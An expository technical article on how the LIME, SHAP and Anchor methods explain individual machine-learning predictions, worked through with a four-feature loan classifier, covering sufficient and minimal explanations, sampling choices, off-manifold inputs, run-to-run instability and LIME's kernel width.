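# LIME, SHAP and Anchor: how sampling-based explanations of single predictions are built, and why they are not guaranteed to be minimal

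## What it means to explain a single prediction

LIME, SHAP and Anchor explain individual predictions of machine-learning models. Given a trained model and one input, each method runs the model on altered copies of that input and summarizes the outputs in a short explanation of the prediction. LIME and SHAP give each feature of the input a numerical score, while Anchor produces an if-then rule.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The LIME team then proposed Anchor in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) to remedy weaknesses they saw in score-based explanations, including LIME.

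LIME, SHAP and Anchor do not guarantee that the features they report are enough to produce the prediction, or that all of those features are needed. We need a few definitions to state these guarantees exactly.

### A loan classifier

A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". An input consists of features, each with its own range of values, and the feature space is the set of all combinations of those values. An instance is the input whose prediction someone wants explained.

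Take a bank whose classifier looks at four yes-or-no features of an applicant: stable income, low debt, guarantor named, guarantor solvent. It approves the loan if

(stable income AND low debt) OR (guarantor named AND guarantor solvent)

and refuses it otherwise. The features are independent of one another. Half of all applicants have a stable income, half have low debt, half name a guarantor, and the solvency feature is true for 80%. (Solvency therefore has a value even for applicants who name nobody, which is artificial but keeps the arithmetic simple.) Four yes-or-no features allow sixteen different applicants, and the classifier approves seven of the sixteen. The income-and-debt route is open to 25% of applicants and the guarantor route to 40%, so the bank approves 1 − 0.75 × 0.60 = 55% of the people who apply.

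The instance is an applicant with a stable income, low debt and a named guarantor who is insolvent. The bank approves the loan, and anyone who can read the formula can see that the applicant qualifies by the first route but not the second. Most classifiers in use can't be read this way. For example, the lending model that Ribeiro and colleagues explained with Anchor adds up the outputs of 400 decision trees.

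### Local, post-hoc and model-agnostic

In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues define explaining a prediction as showing a person text or images that convey how the parts of the instance relate to the model's output. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as contributing to the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can then decide whether to trust the prediction. The definition does not require that sneezing and headache be enough by themselves for the model to predict flu.

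Such an explanation is local, meaning it concerns the prediction for one instance and not the model as a whole. A feature that matters a great deal across the population may have no effect on a particular prediction. At the bank, for example, the guarantor route accounts for more approvals than the income-and-debt route, but it played no part in this applicant's approval.

"Local" has two meanings in the literature. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, call LIME and Anchor local because both methods explore only inputs close to the instance. They call an explanation global if it holds over the entire feature space. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, instead calls these exact, global explanations local because each explains a single instance. For example, the statement "this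 applicant's income and debt guarantee approval, whatever the guarantor's position" is local in the 2022 sense because it explains one applicant's result, but global in the 2019 sense because its truth depends on how the classifier treats other applicants.

LIME, SHAP and Anchor are also post-hoc, meaning that they are applied after training and don't change the model. The alternative is to train a model simple enough for people to understand directly. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, distinguish transparency, which typically assumes full access to a model that people can inspect directly, from explainability, which may have to rely on queries to a black box. They warn that the explanations produced by explainability methods can themselves be misleading or unstable.

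A model-agnostic method chooses inputs and records the model's outputs without examining its internals. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted this property because the same tool then works on any classifier, including future ones, and lets practitioners compare very different models. SHAP is a partial exception, since Lundberg and Lee give both model-agnostic versions and faster ones that use the structure of linear models or neural networks. The exact methods of Ignatiev and colleagues are not model-agnostic, because they need the whole classifier written as a logical formula.

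### On demand or compiled in advance

LIME, SHAP and Anchor produce online explanations, which means they start a new computation each time someone asks about an instance. Other methods can do most of the computation beforehand.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, took the other approach. They convert a classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that checks one feature at a time and ends in yes or no. One of their examples is a probabilistic classifier that detects pregnancy from three test results. Its diagram starts with the urine test, branches on the result to the next test, and always reaches the same decision as the original classifier. The loan classifier compiles into a diagram with four checks. The diagram first checks income and, if income is stable, debt. If either is unfavourable, it checks whether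 there is a guarantor and then whether the guarantor is solvent. One can read explanations for any applicant off the diagram, as well as general facts about the classifier, such as how many of the possible applicants it approves.

The drawback is that the diagram can be very large. For a naive Bayes classifier, one of the simplest probabilistic models, the upper bound that Shih and colleagues cite on the number of nodes grows as b^(n/2), where n is the number of features and b is the largest number of values any feature can take. For yes-or-no features, this bound is on the order of a million nodes with 40 features and a trillion with 80. Actual diagrams can be much smaller, but Marques-Silva reports that exponential growth is common in practice.

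A method can explain predictions one at a time and still be exact. Ignatiev and colleagues also work this way, because they expect it to scale better than compilation, and their explanations come with guarantees over the whole feature space.

### Scores and rules

A feature attribution gives every feature a numerical score. In the general form described by Lundberg and Lee, a base value plus the scores of the features that are present approximates the model's output for the instance. A positive score counts towards the prediction and a negative one against it. A rule instead links some of the instance's feature values to a prediction, as in "if income is stable and debt is low, then approve".

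Scores rank the features and show the direction of each one's effect, which a rule does not. However, a rule applies only to inputs that satisfy its conditions, whereas a list of scores does not show how far from the instance it still holds. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this problem with a model that predicts whether a sentence is positive. In a sentence containing "not bad", LIME gives the word "not" a positive score. A reader who applies that score to a sentence containing "not good" will predict the model's behaviour wrongly. The rule "if 'not' and 'bad' both occur, then positive" avoids this mistake because it requires both words.

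Scores also don't specify which features make up the explanation. A rule selects a set of features, and one can test whether that set is enough to determine the prediction. With scores, someone first has to decide how many of the top-ranked features to include.

### Sufficient sets and minimal sets

A set of the instance's feature values is sufficient if it fixes the prediction whatever values the other features take. Written out for a classifier f, an instance v and a set S of features, the condition is:

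for every input x in the feature space, if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x) = f(v).

A set of features S is sufficient only if every input that agrees with the instance on S receives the same prediction as the instance, so one exception, however rare, is enough to show that S is not sufficient.

For the loan applicant, {stable income, low debt} is sufficient, because these two values satisfy the first route to approval regardless of the guarantor. The set remains sufficient if the named guarantor is added. Adding feature values to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient, since there are fewer inputs left to check. But the guarantor is then redundant, meaning that it can be dropped and the remaining set is still sufficient. A sufficient set with no redundant feature is called subset-minimal.

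| Values held fixed | Can the bank still refuse? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| stable income, low debt | No | Sufficient and subset-minimal |
| stable income, low debt, guarantor named | No | Sufficient, with the guarantor redundant |
| all four | No | Sufficient, with both guarantor features redundant |
| stable income, guarantor named | Yes, if debt is high and the guarantor insolvent | Not sufficient |
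| stable income, guarantor named, guarantor insolvent | Yes, if debt is high | Not sufficient |

This applicant's only subset-minimal sufficient set is {stable income, low debt}. If a set leaves out low debt, debt can be high. The guarantor can also be insolvent, whether or not the set fixes that feature, because this applicant's guarantor is insolvent. Both routes to approval then fail and the bank refuses, so the set is not sufficient. The same argument applies to income. Every sufficient set must therefore contain both stable income and low debt, and any further member is redundant.

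Shih and colleagues call subset-minimal sets prime-implicant explanations, a term from Boolean logic, while Marques-Silva calls them abductive explanations. They are also known as "sufficient reasons". Marques-Silva calls a set that is sufficient but possibly redundant a "weak" abductive explanation.

An instance may have several subset-minimal sets of different sizes. A sufficient set is cardinality-minimal if no other sufficient set is smaller. The loan classifier doesn't show the difference, because every subset-minimal set for every applicant has exactly two members. A university admissions classifier from Shih and colleagues does. Its four features are work experience, first-time application, a pass in the entrance exam and adequate grades, and it admits a candidate when the estimated probability of admission reaches 50%. For a candidate who has all four, their table of the sixteen possible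 candidates yields three subset-minimal sets: {work experience, grades}, {first-time application, exam, grades} and {work experience, first-time application, exam}. Only the first is cardinality-minimal, because it has two features and the others have three.

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) presents cardinality-minimal explanations as a main goal and subset-minimal ones as the more practical choice, because the smallest set is much harder to compute. In this field, "minimal" without qualification may mean either.

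### Too short and too long

An explanation can fail to be a minimal sufficient set of features in two ways. It can be too short, so that the features it names do not guarantee the prediction, or too long, so that some could be removed and the rest would still guarantee it. Ignatiev and colleagues call the first kind optimistic and the second pessimistic.

They give an example of the first from a small model that sorts animals into seven classes. The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchor explains this with a rule of four conditions: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad in the same dataset also meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. A subset-minimal explanation for the viper needs six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. The toad fails the last two because it has four legs and no tail.

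Marques-Silva illustrates an overlong explanation with a decision tree for tic-tac-toe positions. People usually regard decision trees as self-explanatory, and the obvious explanation for a prediction is the path it took through the tree. For one instance, that path tests five squares. Only two are needed, because the prediction stays the same whenever X holds the bottom-right and top-right corners, whatever the other three contain. So explanations can be redundant even when the model is transparent and no sampling is involved.

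An explanation is too short if it omits a condition needed to guarantee the prediction, and too long if it includes one that could be dropped, regardless of how many features it has. The set {stable income, guarantor named, guarantor insolvent} has three members, one more than the applicant's minimal set, but is still too short because it omits low debt. An explanation that is too long makes a true claim about the model with unnecessary conditions, whereas one that is too short makes a false claim, though it may fail only occasionally. Among applicants with a stable income and a named guarantor, the bank refuses only the 10% (0.5 × 0.2) who have both high debt and an insolvent guarantor. Someone who checked the rule "stable income and a guarantor mean approval" against a handful of cases could easily find no exception.

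LIME, SHAP and Anchor are heuristic in the sense that they often give useful answers but do not guarantee sufficiency or minimality. A heuristic method can still have theoretical guarantees of other properties, as SHAP and Anchor do. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one set of scores of the additive form has three properties they consider desirable, and they criticise LIME for choosing its settings "heuristically", meaning without such a derivation. Ribeiro and colleagues attach a probabilistic guarantee to Anchor's rules, and their abstract accordingly puts the word "sufficient" in quotation marks. Vidal and Ferry class local explanation methods as heuristics, along with much of standard machine learning, including gradient-based training. They find the label useful because, on problems small enough to solve exactly, one can measure how far a heuristic answer is from the best one.

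## Sampling around the input

LIME, SHAP and Anchor each make altered copies of the instance by dividing it into parts that a person can recognise, removing some of them, and filling the gaps so that the model receives a complete input. The methods differ in which parts they remove and what they put in the gaps, so they test the model on different inputs.

### Parts a person can read

A model may store a sentence as several hundred numbers and an image as three colour values per pixel. Scores for those numbers would mean little to a reader. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use an interpretable representation, a list of ones and zeros that records which readable parts of the instance are present, whatever features the model uses. The parts are words for text, superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels) for images, and usually columns for tables.

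The loan applicant's description has four parts: stable income, low debt, guarantor named and guarantor insolvent. The list (1, 1, 1, 1) stands for the full description, and (1, 0, 1, 0) stands for a copy that keeps only the stable income and the named guarantor. Lundberg and Lee write h_x for the function that turns such a list back into an input for the model. The function depends on the instance x because, in text for example, the same list picks out different words in different sentences.

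An explanation can include only the parts of the input that someone has chosen. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images "retro". A list of present and absent patches cannot explain that prediction, because the tone belongs to the whole image.

Tabular data requires similar choices. Many models receive a person's occupation as a row of yes-or-no columns, one for each possible job. If LIME treats these columns as separate parts, it creates people with two occupations or none, as Patel (2026) points out in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. Treating occupation as a single part avoids this. By default, LIME's standard software sorts the values of numerical columns such as age into quartiles, so the part is "age in this quartile" rather than the exact age.

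### Filling the gaps

Most models can't run on an input with missing values, so each method has to supply replacements for the parts it switches off.

To make each altered copy of the input, LIME picks at random how many parts to keep, then picks that many at random and blanks the rest. In text, it deletes a word or substitutes a placeholder. In an image, it paints the patch grey or gives it the average colour of its surroundings. Tables have no equivalent of a blank, since every applicant, for example, has some level of debt. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME variants, describes two options for tables, a fixed reference value or a random draw. In Patel's experiments, LIME draws each column separately, using statistics from the training data. When LIME fits its linear model, it gives more weight to the copies closest to the original input.

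SHAP works with many subsets of the features. For each subset S, it keeps the instance's values on S, copies the remaining values from a row of background data (usually a sample of the training data), and runs the model. It then averages the outputs over the background rows:

v(S) = average over background rows z of f(x on S, z elsewhere).

For example, suppose S contains the applicant's stable income and named guarantor. SHAP keeps these two values fixed and takes debt and solvency from other applicants. The bank approves 90% of the resulting copies, so v(S) is 0.90. If S is empty, v(S) is the bank's overall approval rate of 0.55. SHAP calculates its scores from differences between such averages.

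Lundberg and Lee's stricter definition takes replacement values only from inputs that share the kept values, in this case applicants who also have a stable income and a guarantor. A table with dozens of columns may have no such rows, so in practice SHAP usually draws on the whole background. The two averages agree if the features are independent, which Lundberg and Lee present as an optional simplifying assumption. A further simplification replaces each missing feature with its average and runs the model once, which is accurate only if the model is also linear. This would not work for the loan classifier, which does not accept "half low debt" as an input.

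Anchor tests one candidate rule at a time. It keeps the features named in the rule fixed in every copy and redraws the others. The number of copies depends on how close the competing rules are. In a table, as Ribeiro and colleagues describe, it takes all the other values together from a single row of a validation dataset. In text, it replaces the other words with random words of the same part of speech, favouring those with similar meanings. In images, it pastes another picture over the remaining patches.

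The following table compares the three methods on tabular data.

| | LIME | SHAP | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns kept | A random subset | Many subsets in turn | Those in the candidate rule |
| Source of the other values | A separate draw for each column | A background row | A row of validation data |
| Do the new values fit one another? | Not necessarily | Yes, if the row is real | Yes |
| Do they fit the kept values? | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

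### Inputs that never occur

So far the loan applicants' features have been independent, so every combination of values occurs among real applicants. Suppose instead that the bank records a guarantor as solvent only if the applicant has named one. Half of all applicants still name a guarantor, and 80% of those guarantors are solvent, so the solvency feature is true for 40% of all applicants.

Suppose a bank approves an applicant with an unstable income, high debt and a solvent guarantor. To measure what the guarantor's solvency contributes by itself, SHAP keeps that value and copies the other three (income, debt and whether a guarantor is named) from other applicants. Anchor does the same when it tests the rule "if the guarantor is solvent, then approve". Half of the resulting applicants are impossible, because they have a solvent guarantor but have not named any guarantor. The bank approves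 only the quarter of these who qualify through income and debt, so both methods find an approval rate of 62.5% when the guarantor is solvent. Among real applicants with a solvent guarantor the rate is 100%, and all the refusals in the sample are of impossible applicants. Anchor would reject the rule as too unreliable and add "guarantor named", although no real applicant makes that condition necessary.

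Now delete "guarantor named" from the classifier, so that it approves if

(stable income AND low debt) OR guarantor solvent.

The old and new classifiers make the same decision about every real applicant. But if SHAP or Anchor keeps only solvency, the new classifier approves 100% of the copies and the old one 62.5%. Two banks that always make the same decisions would receive different explanations, only because their formulas treat impossible applicants differently. Exact methods can have the same problem because a sufficient set is defined over the whole feature space. The old classifier therefore needs both guarantor values for sufficiency unless someone specifies which combinations are impossible.

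Sampling can combine feature values that don't occur together in real data. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census records, in which SHAP can keep "never married" from the instance and draw "husband" as the person's relationship. Researchers call such inputs "off the data manifold", meaning outside the region that real data occupy. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) argues that Shapley scores based on them can be incorrect and can hide a model's dependence on sensitive attributes. As Patel notes, Slack and colleagues showed that someone can build a biased model that behaves differently on such inputs, so that its LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless.

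Unrealistic inputs can also be informative. Ribeiro and colleagues call Anchor's pasted images "quite unrealistic", but an image network still predicted "beagle" with over 90% confidence for some that showed parts of the dog underwater, in the sky or with a human body. They conclude that the network relies little on features that people would consider essential to a beagle.

An alternative is to draw replacement values that fit the kept ones, as in Lundberg and Lee's original definition. In the example, both classifiers then approve 100% of the copies that keep solvency. However, SHAP can then give credit to a feature that the classifier ignores. The new classifier never reads "guarantor named", but if SHAP keeps only that value and draws the rest from applicants who also named a guarantor, the approval rate rises from 55% to 85%, because most of these applicants have solvent guarantors.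 With independent draws, the rate stays at 55% and the feature gets no credit.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) examines this effect with a model that does not use one of its two features, so that feature should score close to zero. Unlike scores from independent draws, scores from conditional draws were sensitive to the correlation between the two features. The paper's own method, which is restricted to the region where data occur, was much less sensitive than conditional drawing.

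Patel cites an argument by Chen and colleagues that neither kind of draw is always correct, because the choice depends on whether the question is about the model or the data. Independent draws suit someone who wants to know which inputs the formula uses, and conditional draws someone who wants to know what happens to real applicants.

### Different explanations for the same input

Since the copies are random, a second run on the same instance can produce a different explanation. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this instability the most frequent criticism of LIME. Fixing the random seed makes the runs identical, but the explanation then depends on the choice of seed.

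SHAP's randomness comes from which subsets it evaluates and which background rows it uses. With few features it can evaluate every subset, and *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) notes that this leaves no uncertainty from choosing subsets. The choice of background rows still adds uncertainty. If SHAP estimates the 90% approval rate above from 100 randomly chosen applicants, the standard error is 3 percentage points. With 40 applicants it is nearly 5.

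Ribeiro and colleagues expected LIME to be "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant copies get little weight. To measure the noise in both methods, Patel trained a random forest to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and explained its output for 120 people. He ran LIME five times per person with 5,000 copies each, and Kernel SHAP (the main model-agnostic version) three times with 1,500 subsets and 40 background rows. The median rank correlation between repeated runs, where 1 means an identical ordering of the features, was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. As a share of the total scores, the score for age varied about five times as much between LIME runs as between SHAP runs. The top three features typically stayed the same under both methods. However, SHAP used 60,000 model inputs per explanation (1,500 subsets with 40 rows each), twelve times as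 many as LIME.

In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran LIME and SHAP 50 times each on 50 instances from each of four datasets. Both methods used the same background data and the same sample-size setting. The researchers counted how many of the top-ranked features had scores that stayed clearly apart across runs. On two datasets, SHAP's scores were almost identical in every run. On the other two, with a random forest as the model, SHAP did at least as well as LIME for 74% and 96% of the instances, while LIME did at least as well as SHAP for 36% and 16%.

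Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found large differences between SHAP's explanations when they redrew the background, although the results above make SHAP look stable. They kept the trained model fixed and explained each instance five times, each time with a new sample of 100 background rows, a size common in SHAP's official tutorials. For one loan that the model confidently refused, the top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, and savings, checking account and credit history in the second.

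Hwang and colleagues measured how often pairs of runs disagreed by more than a reference level, the average disagreement between two lightly shuffled versions of one ranking. For a neural network called FT-Transformer, the sets of top three features disagreed by more than this in 24% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. The highest figure came from Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of loan records with ten features and 9,000 test cases, where even the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons. The changing background is the likely cause, because Kernel SHAP could evaluate every subset of ten features within its budget. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature kept first place in 96–97% of runs.

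The scores changed little. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the rankings changed because many features had nearly equal scores, so small shifts could reorder them. High confidence in the prediction did not guarantee a stable ranking.

The evidence on Anchor is older and comes from a paper that presents a competing method, *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021). It reports that on Compas, a dataset about reoffending, Anchor gave an average of seven different rules for the same unaltered input, with a wide spread. The paper also tested 100 inputs by adding a little noise to each 50 times without changing the predictions. Anchor gave an average of about 7 to 14 different rules per input on three datasets, while the competing method gave between 1 and 2.

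### Better samplers

Some researchers have tried to make the copies more realistic by learning a sampler from the data. Frye and colleagues propose two methods for SHAP. The first trains a generative model to produce replacement values that fit the kept ones. The second trains a model to predict the average v(S) directly, which they find more stable but less flexible.

*Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* (Lahiri and Edakunni, 2020) replaces LIME's independent draws with a generative network. For each instance, the method trains the network on the 20 most similar training rows and generates 500 synthetic rows. It also replaces LIME's linear model with a small decision tree that has a linear model in each leaf. On three datasets, the complete system matched the original model's predictions on 95–97% of its own synthetic rows, compared with 87–88% for LIME.

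The better match probably comes from the tree. In a separate test on four classification datasets, Lahiri and Edakunni fitted both a tree and a linear model to LIME's own copies. The tree matched 97–99% of the predictions, against 88–93% for the linear model, and switching to the learned sampler hardly changed the tree's result. More realistic copies did not reliably help to identify the features that the model used. Lahiri and Edakunni tested this by explaining decision trees whose relevant features they knew, and checking how many of those features each method ranked in its top half. The new system found 75% against LIME's 72% on one dataset, 82% against 81% on another, and 82% against 98% on the third.

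Other variants select copies more carefully. Among those surveyed by Knab and colleagues, some discard copies that look anomalous, some concentrate on copies near the boundary between two predictions, and some draw only from real neighbours of the instance. S-LIME instead estimates how many copies a stable explanation needs. It is hard to tell which of these works best, because Knab and colleagues found no available code for half of the methods they surveyed, and many papers compare their variant only with the original LIME.

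Hwang and colleagues cite a study in which SHAP's explanations became more stable as the background grew from 100 to 1,000 rows, but a larger background also increases computation time. Even with 100 rows, one run over the 9,000 Give Me Some Credit cases took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. A faster option is to keep the background at 100 rows but choose them to represent the full data well. One such method, Compress Then Explain, reduced disagreement about the top feature from 42.9% to 32.0% in the FT-Transformer experiment.

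Condensing the data into 100 representative points with K-Means made repeated runs far more consistent. But Hwang and colleagues also compared each method with a SHAP run that used the entire training set as background. For a decision tree on the same loan data, the top three features differed from that run's by more than the reference level in 89% of comparisons with K-Means, compared with 6% with randomly chosen rows. Hwang and colleagues do not call this difference an error, because a condensed background changes the averages that SHAP estimates.

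## LIME: fitting a weighted linear model

Once LIME has the model's output for each altered copy of the instance, it fits a linear model to the copies and their outputs. This linear model has one coefficient for each part of the instance, and these coefficients are the scores shown to the reader. Researchers call the fitted model a surrogate because it stands in for the original model near the instance.

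### The objective

In the general form that Ribeiro and colleagues give, the explanation of an instance x is

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimizes L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

Here f is the model being explained and G is a family of models simple enough to read. The function πₓ gives more weight to inputs close to x. The loss L measures how badly a model g in G reproduces f on the weighted inputs, and the penalty Ω grows with the complexity of g. The output of f must be a number, so for a classifier it is either the probability of a class, or 1 if the classifier predicts that class and 0 otherwise.

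G could contain decision trees, with their depth as the penalty, but Ribeiro and colleagues chose linear models. A linear model adds up separate effects, so it can't represent a feature that matters only in combination with another. Suppose a bank approved applicants who had exactly one of two features, and half of all applicants had each feature, independently. A linear model fitted with equal weight on every applicant would give both features a coefficient of zero, although together they determine every decision. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the instance.

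For linear models, the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors:

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is a copy as the model receives it and z′ is the corresponding list of ones and zeros. An exact calculation would cover every possible copy. A 50-word sentence has about 10¹⁵ of them even if the only change is to delete words, so LIME uses a random sample, 5,000 by default. On a 2016 laptop, this took under three seconds for a random forest of 1,000 trees. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

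### The kernel and its width

The weighting function, or kernel, is

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. A small width gives almost all the weight to copies that closely resemble the instance, and a large one treats all copies nearly alike. The user chooses both the distance and the width. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes locality as a modelling assumption for this reason, and notes that a different kernel, without a penalty, turns the same regression into a way of computing Shapley values.

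In LIME's standard software for tables, the distance depends only on how many of a copy's features differ from the instance's. A numerical feature counts as different if it falls into another quartile. A copy with k changed features has the weight exp(−k / 2ν²), where ν is the width, so each further change multiplies the weight by the same factor.

For d features, the default width is √(0.75d) according to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) and 0.75√d according to *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025). A copy in which every feature has changed still has 51% of the weight of an unchanged copy under the first formula and 41% under the second. These percentages are the same for any number of features, so on tables the default kernel gives nearby copies only somewhat more weight than distant ones.

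### Choosing K features

To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty Ω to infinity if more than K coefficients are nonzero, and to zero otherwise. The user picks K in advance. They use a constant K (10 in their image example) and leave adapting it to each instance for future work.

Finding the K features that give the best fit would mean comparing every set of K features. A text of 100 different words has about 17 trillion such sets when K = 10. LIME instead uses the Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalizes the sum of the absolute coefficients. A heavy penalty forces every coefficient to zero, and as the penalty falls, features enter the model a few at a time. Once LIME has selected K features this way, it refits their coefficients by ordinary least squares to remove the shrinkage caused by the Lasso penalty.

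LIME may not select the K features that give the best fit. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) note that LIME offers "no guarantee on the resulting support", where the support is the set of features with non-zero coefficients.

### The loan applicant's coefficients

The loan classifier is small enough that LIME's coefficients can be calculated exactly. The applicant has a stable income, low debt and a named but insolvent guarantor. The linear model has four inputs, each equal to 1 if the copy matches the applicant on that feature and 0 otherwise. The classifier outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. LIME draws each feature separately, so half of the copies match the applicant on income, half on debt, half on having a named guarantor, and 20% on having an insolvent one.

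With equal weights and unlimited copies, each least-squares coefficient is the approval rate among copies that share the applicant's value for that input minus the rate among copies that do not, because the inputs are independent.

- **Stable income:** 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. With a stable income, the bank refuses only if debt is high and the guarantor route is closed (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30). Without one, only the guarantor route remains.
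- **Low debt:** 0.30, by the same calculation.
- **Guarantor named:** 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60. With a guarantor, the bank refuses only if the income-and-debt route is closed and the guarantor is insolvent (0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15).
- **Guarantor insolvent:** 0.25 − 0.625 = −0.375. With a solvent guarantor, the bank refuses only if the income-and-debt route is closed and the applicant has not named the guarantor (0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375).

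The top feature is the named guarantor, although it played no part in this approval. It scores highest because 80% of the copies have a solvent guarantor, and any of those copies that names the guarantor is approved.

Now let each changed feature multiply a copy's weight by w. The effect is the same as drawing copies from a population in which the applicant's own values are more common. A value that originally had probability p now has probability p / (p + (1 − p)w). The features remain independent, so the coefficients are still differences between approval rates. Let a be the new probability of a stable income (and of low debt, and of a named guarantor), and s the new probability of a solvent guarantor. Then

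a = 1 / (1 + w) and s = 4w / (1 + 4w),

and the coefficients are

income and low debt: a(1 − as) each
guarantor named: s(1 − a²)
guarantor insolvent: −a(1 − a²).

As the kernel narrows, w and s approach 0 and a approaches 1. The coefficients become 1, 1, 0 and 0. In this limit, each coefficient shows the effect of changing that feature alone. Changing only income or only debt leads to refusal, while changing only one of the guarantor features makes no difference.

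| Kernel width | Weight factor per change (w) | Income | Low debt | Guarantor named | Guarantor insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (equal weights) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.375 |
| 1.73 (default, first formula) | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 | −0.38 |
| 1.50 (default, second formula) | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.53 | −0.38 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | −0.37 |
| 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.05 | −0.16 |
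| Approaching zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At a width of about 0.85, all four features have the same influence. At smaller widths, income and debt matter most. Both default widths are well above 0.85, and at those widths the guarantor matters most.

A narrow kernel gives the right answer for this applicant but not for everyone. If another applicant has a stable income, low debt and a named guarantor who is solvent, no single change would lead to refusal, because the other route to approval stays open. All four coefficients therefore approach zero, and the explanation is empty even though the applicant has two minimal sufficient sets.

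Narrow kernels also need many copies. Of 5,000 copies of the original applicant, only about 125 differ in income alone. If each had a weight of 0.001, their weights would total 0.125. By default, the software adds a ridge penalty of strength 1, which shrinks large coefficients. With so little total weight, the penalty would push the coefficients towards zero. Garreau and von Luxburg write that all coefficients vanish as the width approaches zero, and their experiments, which include the penalty, show this. Without the penalty and with unlimited copies, the loan coefficients approach 1, 1, 0 and 0 instead.

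### What the coefficients converge to

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that with enough copies, LIME's coefficients for tabular data settle close to fixed values, for which they give an explicit formula. Their analysis follows the standard software but leaves out the ridge penalty and the selection of K features. With a very wide kernel and p bins per feature (four if the bins are quartiles), the formula for feature j reduces to

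βⱼ = p/(p − 1) × (average output when feature j is in the instance's bin − average output overall).

This equals the average output with the feature kept minus the average with it changed, just as in the loan example.

The formula implies that a feature the model never uses has a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. The explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, so one can analyse a random forest tree by tree. But the explanation depends on the instance only through its bins, so two applicants who fall into the same bins on every feature receive the same explanation, even if the model gives them different predictions.

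LIME can also give a feature a high score for an effect that occurs far from the instance being explained. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a regression tree with two features on a function that was flat except for one bump. LIME gave the first feature a high coefficient for instances far from the bump if their value for that feature fell in the same bin as the bump, although the model was flat around them. The loan applicant's guarantor gets its high score in the same way, from applicants whose guarantors are solvent.

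For some instances, the choice of kernel width can give a coefficient of zero to a feature that the model uses. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) showed this in *Explaining the Explainer* for a simplified setting with linear models, Gaussian data and weights based on exact distances instead of bins. The coefficients were proportional to the model's partial derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes with each feature. The constant of proportionality depended on the kernel width and on the instance's position within its bin, and for some positions it was zero at a critical width.

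Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on a model that computes 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignores eight other features. With a kernel width of 1, LIME's coefficients for the first two features were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model depends equally strongly on both. With a kernel width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation and the first remained. They advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients.

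Their later analysis found that the width has no effect on LIME's coefficients for a linear model in the standard software. The number of bins, however, can reduce a coefficient to zero. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10 and the instance's value is just above zero. With four bins, the centre of the instance's bin is 2.5 and the centres of the others average −0.83, so LIME's coefficient is 3.33 times the model's own. With five bins, the instance's bin is centred on zero and the other centres also average zero, so LIME's coefficient is zero. In an experiment with ten such features, changing from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

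For non-linear models, the width affects the coefficients even in the standard software. In a test on wine data, Garreau and von Luxburg found a coefficient that changed sign as they varied the width. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that a slight change in width could greatly change the coefficients for a random forest.

Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a large width to keep coefficients from vanishing or changing sign, and they consider the default width satisfactory. This advice favours stability over locality. For the loan applicant, LIME ranks the irrelevant guarantor first when the width is large.

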